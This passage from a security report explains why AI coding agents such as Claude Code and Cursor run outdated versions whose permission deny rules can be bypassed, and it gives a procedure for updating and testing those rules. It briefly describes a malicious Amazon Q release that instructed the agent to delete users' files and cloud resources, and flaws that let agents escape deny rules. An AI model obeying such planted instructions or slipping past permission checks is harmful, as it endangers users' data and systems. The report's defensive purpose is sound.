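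According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's own installer sets up automatic updates, which download in the background and take effect the next time Claude Code starts. A session left open therefore keeps running the old version until the user restarts it. Copies installed through the package managers Homebrew, WinGet, apt, dnf and apk don't update themselves by default, although users can turn on automatic updates for Homebrew and WinGet. For copies installed through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, the usual command for updating global packages may not install the newest release, so Anthropic tells users to install the latest version by name instead.

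Users can also choose how soon to receive releases. The default channel, "latest", offers each one immediately, while "stable" offers a version that is typically about a week old and skips releases with major regressions. Anthropic's standard instructions for Linux package managers use the stable channel, so people who follow them typically wait about a week for a release, plus however long they take to run the upgrade.

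Companies often pin a version, which means they stay on it until they have tested a newer one. Pinning prevents unexpected changes, but it also blocks fixes until someone updates the pin. CyberScoop lists internal vetting, regulated or offline environments, long-running sessions and manual installation among the reasons people fall behind. Keeping Claude Code up to date by hand is a lot of work. mise's *claude*, a page from a tool that installs developer software, shows 144 releases in the 140 days up to 13 June 2026.

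Disk images for build servers and online workspaces are easier to forget. An image is a snapshot of a machine, and every new machine made from it starts with the same software versions. Ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage : npm : @anthropic-ai/claude-code* lists a general-purpose workspace image from Gitpod, dated 16 January 2026, that contained Claude Code 1.0.90. That version had both symbolic-link flaws, the parsing error that Anthropic fixed in 1.0.105, and CVE-2025-66032, which had been public for six weeks when the image came out. Claude Code might update itself after a workspace starts, but the update would take effect only at the next start, and each new workspace would begin with the old copy.

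Ecosyste.ms lists about 20 million downloads of the Gitpod image. That doesn't mean 20 million people ran the old version, because automated systems download images repeatedly and many workspaces that used the image probably never started Claude Code.

Developers build libraries such as the Claude Agent SDK into their own applications. Users of those applications can't update the library and may not know it is there, so they stay exposed to a flaw in it until the developer releases a version that fixes it.

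Editor extensions usually update automatically, but this only helps while the developers keep releasing updates. Roo Code (2026) announced on 20 April that it would end support for its extension on 15 May, saying it no longer believed code editors were the future of programming. The extension had passed three million downloads. Its last version, 3.54.0, came out on the final day of support. The advisory for CVE-2026-110202 followed five months later, when nobody was left to write a fix.

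Cornelißen points out that the extension still installs and runs. An editor that checks for updates will find that 3.54.0 is the newest version, so the user sees nothing wrong. The user stays exposed until they remove the extension.

### How many installations are out of date

There seem to be no public figures for how many people run old versions of any coding agent. Vendors may well know, since the programs constantly contact their servers, but they don't publish the numbers.

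Download counts are a poor guide to which versions people are using. npm shows how many times each version of a package was downloaded in the previous seven days (GitHub, 2021). A build server that installs an old version 500 times a week adds 500 to the count, while a developer who installed it last year and hasn't updated since adds nothing. The counts also exclude installs made without npm. Amplifying, a site that tracks AI developer tools, reports that Claude Code's npm downloads halved in late April 2026, when Anthropic changed the installation method it recommended. The site treats the remaining count as a minimum.

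The nearest evidence concerns software libraries. The monitoring company Datadog found that the median dependency, a library that other software relies on, was 278 days out of date, 63 days more than a year earlier. It also found that half of organisations adopt new library versions within 24 hours of release. These findings are compatible because an organisation may update a few libraries immediately and leave hundreds of others alone. Coding agents that update themselves are probably much more current, while pinned installations and copies inside images are probably more like the libraries.

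### Whether anyone exploits these flaws

The records for Cursor's command-substitution flaw, CVE-2025-54131, list no attacks. In GCVE's *Cursor bypasses its allow list to execute arbitrary commands* (2025), CISA's entry from 4 August 2025, three days after publication, gives exploitation as "none". GCVE also shows the Exploit Prediction Scoring System's estimate of the probability that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days, which was about 0.5% on 23 October 2026. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2025-54131* shows 0.3%, probably from a different day.

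CISA's entries for Cursor's built-ins flaw and the two symbolic-link flaws in Claude Code are equally early and also record no exploitation. None of the records or write-ups for these cases describe a confirmed attack through a deny-rule flaw.

An attack that exploits a deny rule flaw would be hard to see, because security firms detect much exploitation by putting vulnerable servers on the internet and watching who attacks them. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, describes how VulnCheck did this with OpenEMR, a medical records system. Attackers began exploiting five flaws within 24 hours of their CVE assignments. None of the OpenEMR flaws appeared in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, so a flaw's absence from that catalogue is weak evidence that attackers aren't using it.

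An attacker can scan the internet for OpenEMR servers, but to reach a coding agent on a laptop, they usually have to plant a file or web page and wait for the agent to read it. This makes mass attacks within a day much less likely. It also means bait servers wouldn't record the attack, and the developer might not notice it either.

The broadest available figure comes from VulnCheck. By 13 November, it had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 and 1,363 flaws from that year that attackers had exploited, or about 1.4% (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) gives a similar share for flaws that AI tools discovered.

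The 1.4% figure covers every kind of software, and flaws from October have had little time to attract attackers, so it should not be read as the chance that a particular Claude Code flaw will harm a particular user. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation data, deliberately omits the share of published flaws that are exploited. The number of published flaws grows partly because more organisations can issue CVE numbers, so that share could stay flat or fall while the number of attacks rises.

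For the flaws that attackers do use, the time available to install an update is shrinking. According to VulnCheck, the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that when a working demonstration was public, 88% of attacks began within 48 hours of the demonstration's release. This matters for coding agents because people who find flaws in them often publish demonstrations.

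CISA's June 2026 directive to US federal agencies is a reasonable guide to urgency. It sets deadlines for fixes based on whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are known to use the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. The strictest deadline is three days. CISA judged that attackers couldn't automate the Cursor command-substitution attack but could gain total control through it. A flaw like that isn't an emergency on an ordinary laptop, but it deserves faster action on a build server that holds deployment keys and automatically runs an agent on bug reports from strangers, because there the attacker chooses what the agent reads and nobody is watching.

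### The case for waiting

The best argument against installing updates immediately is that the update may be malicious, in which case the people who update fastest get it first.

This has happened to makers of coding tools at least three times. In July 2025 an outsider got code into an official release of Amazon's Q extension for Visual Studio Code. The code instructed the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources, but Amazon said an error kept the code from working. In February 2026 someone used a stolen publishing token to release a version of Cline's command-line package that also installed OpenClaw on the user's machine.

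The third case involved Mistral's npm libraries, not its Vibe agent. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-44735 · Npm · @Mistralai/Mistralai+2* (2026) reproduces a notice in which Mistral blames an automated worm and a developer's compromised device. The malicious versions were available for a little over three hours, from 22:45 UTC on 11 May to 01:53 UTC on 12 May.

Deny rules do not protect against this sort of attack, because the attacker has either changed the program that enforces them or runs code before that program starts.

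An update can also accidentally undo an earlier fix. Claude Code 2.0.34, released in November 2025, stopped the tool from running a certain command before the user had accepted a project as trusted. The security firm Manifold found the same behaviour again in version 2.1.193, from June 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026). Anthropic had fixed that route again by 2.1.196. Someone who installed every release promptly would have received the fix, lost it and then got it back. The same disclosure covered eight flaws in seven agents. Four had no fix when it was published, so prompt updating couldn't help with those.

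Updates can change settings that people rely on as well, as when Anthropic made auto mode the default.

For these reasons, many developers wait a week or more before upgrading, CyberScoop reports. Yossi Pik of Backslash Security said the choice is between a less stable version and a few days of hoping nothing happens. Backslash has a commercial interest in making the delay sound alarming, but developers do face this tradeoff.

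Delaying an update protects users only if the delay lasts longer than the bad release stays available. A one-day delay would have kept out the malicious Mistral libraries and the Cline package, which Cline replaced within hours. The Amazon release stayed up for several days, so only a longer delay would have helped. Delays also work only if someone examines the release in the meantime. Security firms now routinely scan new packages, but if nobody examines a release, the user installs the same malicious code when the delay ends.

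Waiting a week to update adds seven days to the exposure window, which is less than monthly updating adds on average. Attackers rarely seem to exploit these flaws in the first week, so a delay of a few days is a sensible precaution for packages that come through a public registry. A setting should count the days, though, because plans to update later tend to leave software outdated, as in the Gitpod image.

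### How a security exception works

A security exception lets an urgent fix skip the delay. The update tool normally holds each release until it reaches a set age, such as seven days, but it also checks the installed version against a database of advisories. If an advisory lists that version as vulnerable, the tool installs the fixed version immediately. GitHub's update service, Dependabot, applies its waiting period to routine updates but not to security updates.

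The exception applies only once an advisory is published, and advisories for coding agents tend to be late. Of the six flaws in the first table, only Cursor's CVE-2025-54131 had a public record within a week of its fix. For that flaw, an exception would have cut a seven-day delay to three days. For the other five, the delay would have ended before an advisory could trigger the exception. With the Claude Agent SDK, a developer on a seven-day delay would have had the fix 84 days before the advisory. The exception is still worth having, since it does no harm when it isn't needed, but the length of the delay matters more.

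An exception should rely on an advisory database, not the release notes, because someone who has stolen a publishing token can write "urgent security fix" in the notes of a malicious release.

Anthropic doesn't describe any exception for security fixes to the delay on Claude Code's stable channel. A user on that channel who learns of a serious flaw can get the fix without waiting by switching to the latest channel or installing the fixed version by number. When the user switches back, Claude Code offers to keep the newer version until the stable channel catches up. Accepting the offer prevents a return to the flawed version.

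### A procedure for keeping deny rules working

1. **Set a minimum version.** Anthropic's `requiredMinimumVersion` makes Claude Code refuse to start if it is too old. Administrators put it in managed settings, which users can't override. It does more than the similarly named `minimumVersion`, which only stops updates from installing something older. Snowflake's coding tool has an equivalent, which Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* recommends for policies that depend on a particular security fix. A company that also sets a maximum version has to raise it whenever a fix lies above it.

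Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.162 to v2.1.165 Major Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic added this check in version 2.1.163, so older copies presumably ignore the setting. Version 1.0.90 in the Gitpod image, for example, would still start. Someone has to look for such copies in images and on build servers and replace them.

2. **Turn on automatic updates, and follow advisories as well.** Advisories come too late to be the signal for updating. They are useful for finding forgotten copies, and for deciding whether an agent that ran a flawed version on untrusted content could have exposed a password that now needs changing. Release notes fill in some of what advisories leave out. After an update, restart any long-running session, and use `claude doctor` to see whether the last update attempt succeeded.

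3. **Test the rules after updating, with nothing real at stake.** Make an empty folder containing a file with a made-up password in it and a small script that only prints a word. Add deny rules for both, then ask the agent to read the file and run the script. Repeat the reading test through a symbolic link, since that has failed twice before. Use the same permission mode as for real work.

The tool should refuse each request outright. If it asks for approval instead, the rule has failed in the way that several did in April 2026. The refusal should also come from a permission rule. If the model itself declines to try the command, the request never reaches the command gate and the rule goes untested. A pass shows only that the rule blocks the forms of the command that the developer tried.

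4. **Replace tools that no longer get updates.** Roo Code recommends Cline to its former users, and Cornelißen reports that both Cline and Kilo Code, which grew out of Roo Code, are still under development. Anyone who can't switch at once should turn off automatic approval of commands, because CVE-2026-110202 depends on it. The old rules need rewriting and testing in the new tool, which may resolve conflicts between them differently.
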